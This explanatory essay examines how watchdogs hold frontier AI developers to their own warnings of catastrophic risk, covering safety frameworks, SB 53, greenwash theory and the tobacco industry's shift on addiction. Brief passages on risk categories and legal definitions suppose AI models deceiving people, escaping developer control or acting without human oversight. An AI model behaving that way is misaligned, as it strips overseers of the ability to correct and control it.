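# Watchdogs and AI companies that warn of catastrophic risk

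## What AI companies say about catastrophic risk, and what watchdogs do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several of them have publicly warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and have published promises about how they will prevent one. Watchdogs are outside people or groups that check a company's conduct and publish what they find. They cannot demand documents, fine anyone or stop a product launch, so their influence depends on what they can show regulators, journalists, investors and the public.

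When a company denies doing harm, as tobacco and chemical makers did for decades, a watchdog first has to find the harm, which may take years to appear and may look like ordinary illness. It then has to prove the cause, usually with medical or laboratory research, while the company points to other explanations. To show that the company is to blame, the watchdog also has to learn what managers knew and when, and most of the evidence is in internal files that only a lawsuit, a leak or an official inquiry will bring out.

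When a frontier developer publicly warns of catastrophe, watchdogs don't need leaked documents to show that its leaders think AI is dangerous. The head of Anthropic, for example, publishes essays about the danger. But the worst harms have not happened, so watchdogs have no victims to count and no cause to trace. For now, they can mostly check whether the company keeps its promises.

### The companies' warnings

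An acknowledgment is a company's own public statement that its product could do grave harm. The best-known one is the Center for AI Safety's single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023 with an *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed in total, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The organisers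 noted in their forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that Meta's executives had not signed.

The sentence contains no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would come about, and it does not commit its signatories to anything. A watchdog can cite it to show that these executives knew of the danger, but not that they broke a promise.

Altman's level of alarm has varied over the years. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", according to a collection of executives' remarks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. By 2025 he expected the arrival of far more powerful AI to feel "impressive but manageable". He sounded alarmed again on 14 September 2026, when he said that AI progress "could go very badly", as reported in *Sam Altman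 reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how far superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, may outstrip people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quoted their statement that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Altman and Brockman's post also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

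The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's leaders bring up extreme risks regularly and without prompting. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity would soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough to wield it. He also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He was harsher on 13 September, when he said in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Like Altman, he gives large benefits as a reason to build the technology anyway, and he has suggested to CBS News that AI might fit a century of medical progress into five or ten years.

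In October 2026, in the filing that a company makes before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages describing the business and the offering, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The page count is weak evidence that Anthropic believes its warning, because companies must disclose such risks and may be sued if they leave something out.

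In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, followed up his September call for a slowdown with what he pitched as a second part (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). The wait is a response to fears of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build stronger successors without human involvement. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to tighten security and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei argued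 that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both measures concern work inside the company, and outsiders have no obvious way to confirm either.

Hassabis said in October 2023 that "we must take the risks of AI as seriously as other major global challenges", and gave climate change as the example. In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, useful but potentially "terribly destructive". His latest recorded position is that he would support a pause in frontier development, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes his call, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as heavily conditional. By contrast, his superior Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing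 out.

Other companies play the danger down, Meta most bluntly. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called fears of existential risk "complete B.S." in 2024, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, likened the debate to a "moral panic". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was milder, classing deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks" but accepting that worry about biological weapons made sense. These remarks are a couple of years old. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that the leaders of Mistral, the leading French developer, consistently downplay frontier risk and at times dismiss it.

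A third group is harder to classify. Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and in 2024 put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent, yet according to the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, xAI as a company publishes nothing on extreme risks. The Chinese developer Alibaba Cloud rarely discusses the subject. The chief executive of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A watchdog that studies the whole industry therefore has to deal with some companies that warn openly of the risk and others that come close to denying it.

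### What a safety framework is

An acknowledgment is a company's public statement that a danger exists. A commitment is a company's promise to the public about its own conduct. The most important commitments are in documents called safety frameworks, where a company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

Such a document consists mainly of if-then rules. Here is a simplified, invented example: if tests show that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, then the company will not release the model until filters block such requests and security keeps thieves from copying it. The level of ability in the "if" half is the risk threshold, and the "then" half lists the safeguards. Some companies have gone further and made a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required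 safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is a real example. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explained, OpenAI committed itself to assess each new model for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

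The company is to give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, it used that framework to rate its model GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced attacks on its own.

A rule of this kind lets a watchdog check whether the company ran the test, reported the result and put the safeguard in place. But the same company chooses the threshold, designs the test, runs it and interprets the outcome. If it sets the threshold high or words it vaguely, it can keep every promise and still release a model that outsiders consider dangerous. The Future of Life Institute therefore looks at how a company identifies and measures risks and who inside the company has authority to act, as well as the safeguards themselves.

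### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their first joint promises, which were voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers set during training that a thief would need to copy a model. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and much of the wording was loose enough to make a breach hard to prove.

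Sixteen companies made more specific promises in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which amounts to a commitment to pause. Meta and Mistral signed despite their doubts about extreme risk. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also signed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework.

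Governments then began to make the practice mandatory. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice, whose safety chapter calls for a written framework. The company must send the full framework to the European Commission's AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may see little of it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

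California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation.

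### What SB 53 requires

Legislators gave a reason for moving beyond voluntary promises. The major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice, they found in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must

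- write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten topics, among them its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights and the risks of using its models internally;
- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report, no later than the release of a new model, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
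- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and in good faith;
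- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and not retaliate if they take well-founded concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

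SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for them. The maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. An earlier version of the bill had a ceiling of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits and set penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

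The law leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. The company must describe its thresholds, but no official sets them, and the law doesn't require it to promise a halt. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini. Once a company has chosen its rules, though, it is legally bound to follow them, so a watchdog's comparison of what the company said and did carries legal weight that it lacked under the White House and Seoul promises. The law also bans misleading statements, so a large developer could face the same penalty for knowingly telling the public that its models carried no catastrophic risk when they did.

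Outsiders still have a limited view. Incident reports and summaries of risk from the internal use of models are exempt from California's public records law, and companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

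### The watchdogs

Forlini reported that the Midas Project, Johnston's nonprofit, calls itself a watchdog and wants AI to serve everyone rather than only the firms that build it. It compares companies' promises with what they publish when they release a model, and publicizes the gaps it thinks it has found.

The Future of Life Institute, also a nonprofit, works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it publishes a scorecard that rates companies against a fixed list of criteria. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies, and gave none an overall grade above C+.

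Some academics also score AI companies. Researchers at Stanford University, for instance, publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose about their models.

Some of these critics agree with the heads of the companies that AI could cause a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, signed the 2023 extinction statement along with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Another panel member, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, initiated it. They disagree with the companies over what to do about the danger. Can outside watchdogs make companies act on their own warnings without the power to compel them? And does a company's open warning weaken or replace the criticism that outsiders would otherwise make?

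## How a company's warning could help or weaken its critics

Most of the theory that bears on these two questions comes from research on pollution and on corporate social responsibility (CSR), the work that companies say they do for the good of society. Companies publish good intentions, watchdogs compare them with what the companies do, and scholars disagree over whether anyone behaves better as a result. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a frontier developer that warns of extinction is sharing bad news about its own product, unlike an oil company that advertises its wind farms. The promises that come with the warning are a closer parallel, since a company makes them at least partly to look responsible.

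### From a warning to accountability

The case that an acknowledgment helps critics rests on a change in what they have to prove. Once a company has conceded the danger and promised to guard against it, the critic can skip the proof of danger and argue like this:

1. The company has said publicly that its product could do grave harm.
2. It has promised to take particular steps against that harm.
3. A company that concedes a grave danger and promises to guard against it owes the public those steps.
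4. Outsiders can find out whether the company took the steps.
5. The company did not take them.
6. Therefore, the company has failed by its own standard.

Critics can make this argument without settling how likely a catastrophe is. It is as available to those who think talk of extinction is overblown as to those who fully believe it.

The promise matters more than the warning here, because a watchdog could catch a company breaking a promise even if the company had never warned of anything. The warning makes the breach harder to excuse. Executives who have listed AI alongside nuclear war as a risk can't easily dismiss a skipped safety test as a paperwork error. A warning without a promise, like the 2023 extinction statement, supports only premise 1 of the critic's argument.

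The argument can fail at premise 2 if the company's wording is vague. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) treats statements about corporate social responsibility as "commissives", a term from the philosophy of language for utterances that commit the speaker to a course of action. Some commit the speaker to far more than others. "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030" is a promise that people can check in 2030. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" could be a description, a forecast or a wish, so BP could deny any reading that caused it trouble. According to Christensen and colleagues, many companies are vague on purpose so that different audiences can interpret their statements as they like. This can backfire. BP's slogan attracted spoofs and increased the pressure on the company to give up fossil fuels, so the public may treat even a slogan as a promise. But a watchdog that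 relies on a slogan has to argue about what the company meant before it can address the company's conduct.

Premise 4 fails when the promised act happens where outsiders can't see it, as with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised. A promise to publish a document by a certain date is much easier to check. Watchdogs therefore have a reason to concentrate on paperwork, even though a company could publish every report on time while running poor tests.

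A company can also rewrite a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. Premise 5 is then false, because the company has complied with the current version of the promise. Because of SB 53, critics of a large developer will learn of such a change and can attack the reasons for it, but they can no longer point to a broken promise.

Even if all the premises hold, the critic has shown that the company is inconsistent, not that it is dangerous. A company that promised a great deal can fall short of its promises and still have a safer product than a rival that promised very little.

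### Whether talk can bind a company over time

In an earlier, more hopeful paper, *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), the same three scholars, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, argued that a gap between a company's words and its conduct is not necessarily a bad thing, because the words may stimulate better conduct. They use "aspirational talk" to mean a company's descriptions of itself that it cannot yet live up to. Such talk gives employees a goal and gives outsiders a standard to cite when they complain. Managers who know that others may hold them to a statement may also start to feel committed to it.

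Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen later put more stress on outside pressure. In *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), they wrote that aspirations lead to better practice provided that people inside and outside the company take the goals seriously and demand action. One of their favourable cases is Royal Dutch/Shell. According to research they cite, the company's talk of sustainable development forced it into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to change some of what it did. They also describe a discouraging case, in which Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms all declared support for ending child slavery, yet child labour remained the basis of cheap cocoa production in West Africa.

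Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, expects talk to have the opposite effect. As Christensen and colleagues describe his view, companies use talk in one direction to compensate for action in the other. For example, a company that sets up a council on gender equality reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the problem, and can then postpone dealing with it. If Brunsson is right, an AI company's warnings could make caution less likely, because the public would assume that responsible people were already worrying about the risk.

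Nike's campaign for equality in sport shows how hard it can be to tell who is right about a particular company. Critics used the campaign's slogan to point out that Nike paid its own workers unequally. Nike gave grants worth millions of dollars for equality in communities, and its chief executive promised to review salaries and bonuses, but the company did not equalise pay at once. Christensen and colleagues call the grants "displaced action" because the grants did nothing about the pay gap. They also think that a company in this position has admitted what it ought to do, and that critics can use the admission. Brunsson could fairly reply that Nike's response let it put off equalising pay.

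Companies naturally prefer to believe that their public statements commit them to act. One executive called such statements a "commitment device" in Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US, according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*. People whose job is to make these statements have an incentive to believe that they work. Employees elsewhere in the company may be more sceptical. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes how managers' flattering talk draws scrutiny from their own staff, who disengage if the managers continue regardless. In this account, things improve only if managers adopt a style of talk that allows open disagreement.

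The hopeful theory sets no deadline, so its defenders can always say that a company needs more time. This weakness matters more for AI than for cocoa. A chocolate maker that cleans up its supply chain ten years late still does some good, but a frontier developer's safeguards are useless if they arrive after the catastrophe they were meant to prevent.

### Pre-empting regulation

A company may also promise restraint so that a law seems unnecessary. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assumed that people who want a law must organise and lobby for it, and will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the campaign costs. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and winning it would cost 60. The public campaigns and comes out 40 ahead. But if the company voluntarily delivers half of the benefit first, the law would add only 50, which is less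 than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign.

With these numbers, the public is better off than if it had fought for the law, because it gets a benefit of 50 without paying for a campaign. So pre-emption isn't always a trick, but the company has to deliver the restraint and keep delivering it. Promises about AI are easier to take back than new pollution controls. If a developer's promises persuade legislators to drop a bill and the developer then loosens those promises, the public has neither the law nor the restraint.

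Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. This is good evidence that companies restrain themselves under threat, but weaker evidence that their restraint prevents laws.

Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons that economists have proposed for voluntary restraint, including fewer inspections, protection from boycotts and future liability, and the hope of prompting stricter standards that raise rivals' costs. A company with this last motive wants a law to pass, so its warnings would help the people campaigning for regulation, at least until they disagreed with the company over what the law should contain.

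Weak promises may be a sign of weak politics rather than a cause of it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggested that governments may turn to voluntary agreements when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. The White House commitments of July 2023 could be an example. If Congress was not going to pass an AI law anyway, the companies' promises did not replace one.

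California's experience only partly fits pre-emption. The companies' voluntary frameworks did not prevent SB 53, though they may have helped keep it mild. It is hard to say whether California would have passed a stricter law if the companies had promised nothing.

### Co-optation

Co-optation means drawing critics into a company's plans, funding or way of framing a problem so that their opposition weakens. The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the classic study. It examines the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and tried to develop a poor region. Powerful local farming interests could have obstructed the agency, so it brought them in by running much of its agricultural work through the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the main farmers' lobby. This won the agency support but also gave the farming interests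 influence over it, and it ended up taking their side against other federal farm programmes.

In Selznick's account, the outsiders and the organisation changed each other. He distinguished such cases, where outsiders gain real power, from those where an organisation gives them a seat and a share of the responsibility but keeps control of the decisions.

A frontier developer might invite a critic to test a model before release, comment on a draft safety framework or join an advisory board. The critic learns things that outsiders can't, but could lose that access by attacking the company in public. The company's warnings make such an invitation hard to refuse, because a critic who fears AI may well want to help a company that claims to share that fear. A cigarette maker that denied its products caused cancer, by contrast, had little to offer a cancer researcher who wanted people to stop smoking.

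A critic's silence after accepting a company's invitation does not prove co-optation. People who accept may already have been milder critics, and some may have dropped a complaint because the company fixed the problem. To show co-optation, a researcher would have to compare what the same people said before and after accepting, and check whether the company changed anything in return.

### The authority of the one who warns

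Even critics who take no money and attend no meetings may lose influence. A company that warns about its own product speaks, or seems to speak, against its commercial interest, so listeners may think it honest and trust what it says next. Frontier developers also know more about their models than anyone else, so an official who wants to understand the danger has good reasons to ask the people who built the model and raised the alarm. Philip Morris, by contrast, could hardly have offered to advise on the dangers of smoking while it still denied them.

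A company that warns of catastrophic risk can influence which dangers get attention and which remedies look realistic. Christensen and colleagues note that companies sometimes move early in new fields, where the public knows little, and try to make their own definitions of words such as "accountability" and "transparency" standard. They could do the same with "safety". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets thresholds for four dangers, and job loss is not one of them. If "AI safety" comes to mean only what such frameworks cover, critics who worry about AI taking people's jobs may have trouble being heard.

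This mechanism can also help the critics. An alarming statement is more persuasive from a product's maker than from a campaigner, and anyone can quote it. A legislator who wants strict rules could use Amodei's essays to argue for measures that Amodei opposes. We can't tell from theory alone whether the warning gives more authority to the company or to its critics, because that depends on how audiences react.

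### How punishing exaggeration can make companies say less

At the Earth Summit in Johannesburg in 2002, activists gave BP a mock award for "Best Greenwash". BP had been advertising its investments in renewable energy without mentioning its large efforts to find more oil. Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, got less attention from activists. If watchdogs criticise only the companies that claim to be good, companies may decide it is safer not to make such claims.

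Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled this problem mathematically. They define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad news. Electric utilities did this in a voluntary US reporting programme between 1995 and 2003. The rules let them report successful projects without giving their total emissions. Participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas the utilities that stayed out reduced theirs.

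In the model, a company has two activities. Each turns out well for the environment with probability r, which adds u to the company's market value, or badly, which adds a smaller amount d. The manager learns each result early with probability θ. The manager can withhold a result but can't lie about it, because outsiders can verify whatever the company publishes. Investors know r and θ but not the results, and they price the company at its expected value. If the company publishes a success and says nothing about its other activity, a watchdog investigates. If the company is hiding a failure, the watchdog proves it with probability α and then runs a campaign that costs the company P.

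The manager has a real decision to make only after learning of one success and one failure:

- Publishing both results makes the company worth u + d.
- Publishing only the success brings a higher price, because investors think that the manager may not know the other result. It also brings an expected penalty of αP.
- Publishing nothing carries no penalty, because the company has made no claim that the watchdog could attack.

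Without a watchdog, the manager publishes only the success. If a watchdog can impose a penalty and investors expect companies to be open about failures, investors will value a missing result at its average, ru + (1 − r)d, which is r(u − d) more than a known failure is worth. The company therefore benefits from hiding a failure only if r(u − d) is greater than the expected penalty, αP. The most it could gain by hiding a failure is u − d, so greenwash disappears if the expected penalty is at least that large. With a milder penalty, companies with middling chances of success still risk greenwash.

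Some companies that give up greenwash go silent instead of becoming open. Under the heavy penalty, a company publishes both results if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and publishes nothing if r is above it. This threshold is about 0.67 for a company that learns half of its results early and about 0.91 for one that learns nine-tenths of them. When r is low, everyone already expects failures, so admitting one does the company little harm and a proven success helps it a lot. When r is high, investors are already counting on success, so an admitted failure would hurt the company more than good news would help it. Campaigns against greenwash may cause these companies to "clam up", as Lyon and Maxwell put it.

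Silence protects a company only while investors believe that it may not know its own results. As they become more certain that it does know, they start to assume that a silent company is hiding something, and disclosure becomes the better choice. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that get companies to measure their environmental impact, even if measuring does nothing to reduce it. By the same reasoning, a law that makes AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities would help watchdogs, because a company that has run the tests can't claim that it doesn't know the results.

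There is fairly good evidence that scrutiny makes risky companies say more. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. There is less evidence of companies saying less, perhaps because silence is harder to count. In one set of interviews that Lyon and Maxwell cite, many managers worried that people would see publicity about their good works as self-serving. Later research by Lyon and a colleague studied companies that understate their environmental progress and companies that exaggerate it. Exaggeration was more common among growing companies and those seeking approval for new projects. "Companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely," Lyon said in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*.

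The model fits reports on finished safety tests better than it fits safety frameworks. Like the disclosures in the model, a test report describes something that has already happened. A safety framework is mostly a set of promises, which nobody can verify on the day the company makes them. Also, the watchdog in the model attacks every half-truth it can prove, while a real watchdog could choose its targets by considering whether an attack on one company will scare the others into silence.

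### A worked example

The same problem arises with promises, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company is deciding whether to promise that it will hold back any model whose safeguards are not ready. The promise is worth 10 to the company in goodwill. It conflicts with a release that the company wants to make 40 percent of the time, and the company breaks it whenever that happens. A watchdog catches half of the breaches, and each one that it catches costs the company 60. The expected cost of making the promise is

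0.4 × 0.5 × 60 = 12

The company would lose 2 on average by promising and nothing by staying silent, so it stays silent. With a less effective watchdog that caught only 40 percent of breaches, the expected cost would fall to 9.6, and the company would make the promise and keep breaking it.

Now suppose that silence has a price as well. Perhaps a scorecard gives the lowest grade to companies that publish no commitments, and some customers leave as a result. A penalty of 5 reverses the choice:

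| | Silence is free | Silence costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the promise | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | −5 |
| Better choice | Stay silent | Make the promise |

Any penalty above 2 would be enough. But the company still breaks its promise whenever keeping it would interfere with a release, so the public has gained only a promise that a watchdog can check.

Getting the company to keep its promise is harder. Suppose that releasing a model on time is worth 40 to it. If the watchdog catches half of all breaches, the expected penalty for breaking the promise is 30, so the company would release the model anyway. If the watchdog catches every breach, the penalty is 60, and the company would hold the model back. But giving up 40 in 40 percent of cases loses it 16 on average, and the promise is worth only 10. Promising would leave the company 6 worse off, so it would rather stay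 silent and accept the penalty of 5. The penalty for silence has to be more than 6 for the company to both make the promise and keep it. As watchdogs get better at catching breaches, the penalty for silence has to rise too, or companies will stop promising.

Customers may not penalise a company for staying silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) argues that people tend to believe the most agreeable story they can rationalise, so they may give a silent company the benefit of the doubt. The post concludes that disclosure should be mandatory. SB 53 already requires disclosure from large frontier developers.

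A company that has to disclose can still be vague or bury what matters in detail. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes research on companies that reported many minor environmental indicators and left out the important ones. Scrutiny from civil society was one of the main influences on how much companies did this. Laws like SB 53 therefore still need watchdogs to read the frameworks and notice what is missing.

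### What each view predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about what companies, critics and officials will do.

| View | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A warning makes a company accountable | Watchdogs catch specific breaches, and regulators, courts or investors make the company pay | Watchdogs prove breaches and nothing happens |
| Aspirational talk binds a company | Conduct catches up with promises when critics keep pressing | The gap stays open, or the company lowers the goal |
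| Promises pre-empt regulation | Companies promise more when a strict law looks likely and retreat once the threat has passed | Companies keep their promises after a bill fails, or legislators turn the promises into strict laws |
| Companies co-opt their critics | Critics become milder or change the subject after they accept money, jobs or access | The same people criticise as sharply as before |
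| Warning gives a company authority | People trust the company more after it warns, and officials adopt its definitions and remedies | The warning lowers trust, or officials use it to justify rules that the company opposes |
| Punishing exaggeration leads to silence | After a watchdog exposes a broken promise, other companies promise less or use vaguer words | Companies go on making specific promises even where silence is free |

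More than one of these views can be right about the same company. For example, a developer's warnings might help shape a law, and a watchdog might then use the developer's framework to get the company fined under that law.

Timing can help distinguish some of these explanations. If a company weakens a promise soon after a strict bill fails, pre-emption is a plausible explanation. If it does so after a watchdog has embarrassed a competitor over a similar promise, fear of exposure is more likely. Competition alone could also produce the same retreat, because a promise to delay is harder to keep when a rival is about to release a better model. Comparing companies that warn, such as Anthropic, with those that play down the danger, such as Meta, would also be useful. If critics have no more success with Anthropic than with Meta, the warnings probably do little for accountability.

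## What happened when tobacco and chemical companies stopped denying harm

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, denied for decades that smoking was addictive before admitting it between 1997 and 2000. Lawsuits forced the company to release millions of internal documents, so researchers can read what its executives hoped to gain from the change. Chemical companies promised to behave better after accidents damaged their reputation. US law required them to report their toxic emissions, so outsiders could check whether they improved.

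### The years of denial

In 1954, the tobacco industry responded to research linking smoking to disease with a nationwide newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2012, *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns*). The companies denied there was proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, but promised to fund research and cooperate with public health officials. A US federal court later found that company lawyers had largely controlled the industry's supposedly independent research bodies, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group.

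Some executives went further and made what amounted to a pause commitment. One from Philip Morris said in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that its product was harmful. "If our product is harmful, we'll stop making it," an executive said in 1972. The campaign group Corporate Accountability quoted both remarks in *Advocates unmask Philip Morris International's continued investments in cigarettes* (2024). The company could make these promises and keep selling cigarettes as long as it was the one deciding whether they were harmful.

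Denying addiction helped tobacco companies in court because they could argue that smokers who sued had freely chosen to smoke. An internal memo at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, warned that this defence would not work for a smoker who was "addicted". But denial had a commercial cost. *Heated tobacco products* suggests that companies may have avoided advertising less harmful products because calling them safer would have meant admitting that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous.

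In 2005 the chemical maker DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle a US government complaint that it had failed to report what it knew about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The company did not admit liability.

### How Philip Morris came to admit addiction

The fullest account of Philip Morris's change of position is *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, by Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018). They first searched the tobacco archive for phrases such as "nicotine addiction", which produced more than 40,000 results, about 11,000 of them from Philip Morris. They then followed up names and projects until further searches turned up nothing new. After discarding duplicates, irrelevant material and documents they couldn't verify, they analysed the remaining 153 and compared them with news reports and the company's public statements.

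The company gave way in stages:

- In 1994 it argued that scientists had no agreed definition of addiction, and that smoking did not qualify because it does not intoxicate.
- In October 1997 it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". It still disagreed with public health officials but promised to stop arguing about it outside court.
- In 1999 its website said the evidence overwhelmingly showed that smoking was addictive "as that term is most commonly used today".
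- In 2000, after critics objected to this wording, it said that the company itself agreed with the evidence.

Legal trouble explains much of the timing. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years to settle with 46 states that were seeking the cost of treating sick smokers. Executives now saw an advantage in admitting that smoking was addictive, because smokers would find it harder to win damages if the company could say it had told them about the danger.

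The federal government sued the tobacco industry in 1999 under a racketeering law, accusing it of deceiving the public. A few weeks later, Philip Morris changed its website to tell people about the risks of smoking. Its lawyers argued that the court could find the company liable only if it was likely to commit fraud in future, and that the new website made this impossible. The argument failed, and in 2006 the court ruled against the companies and permanently barred them from denying that nicotine is addictive.

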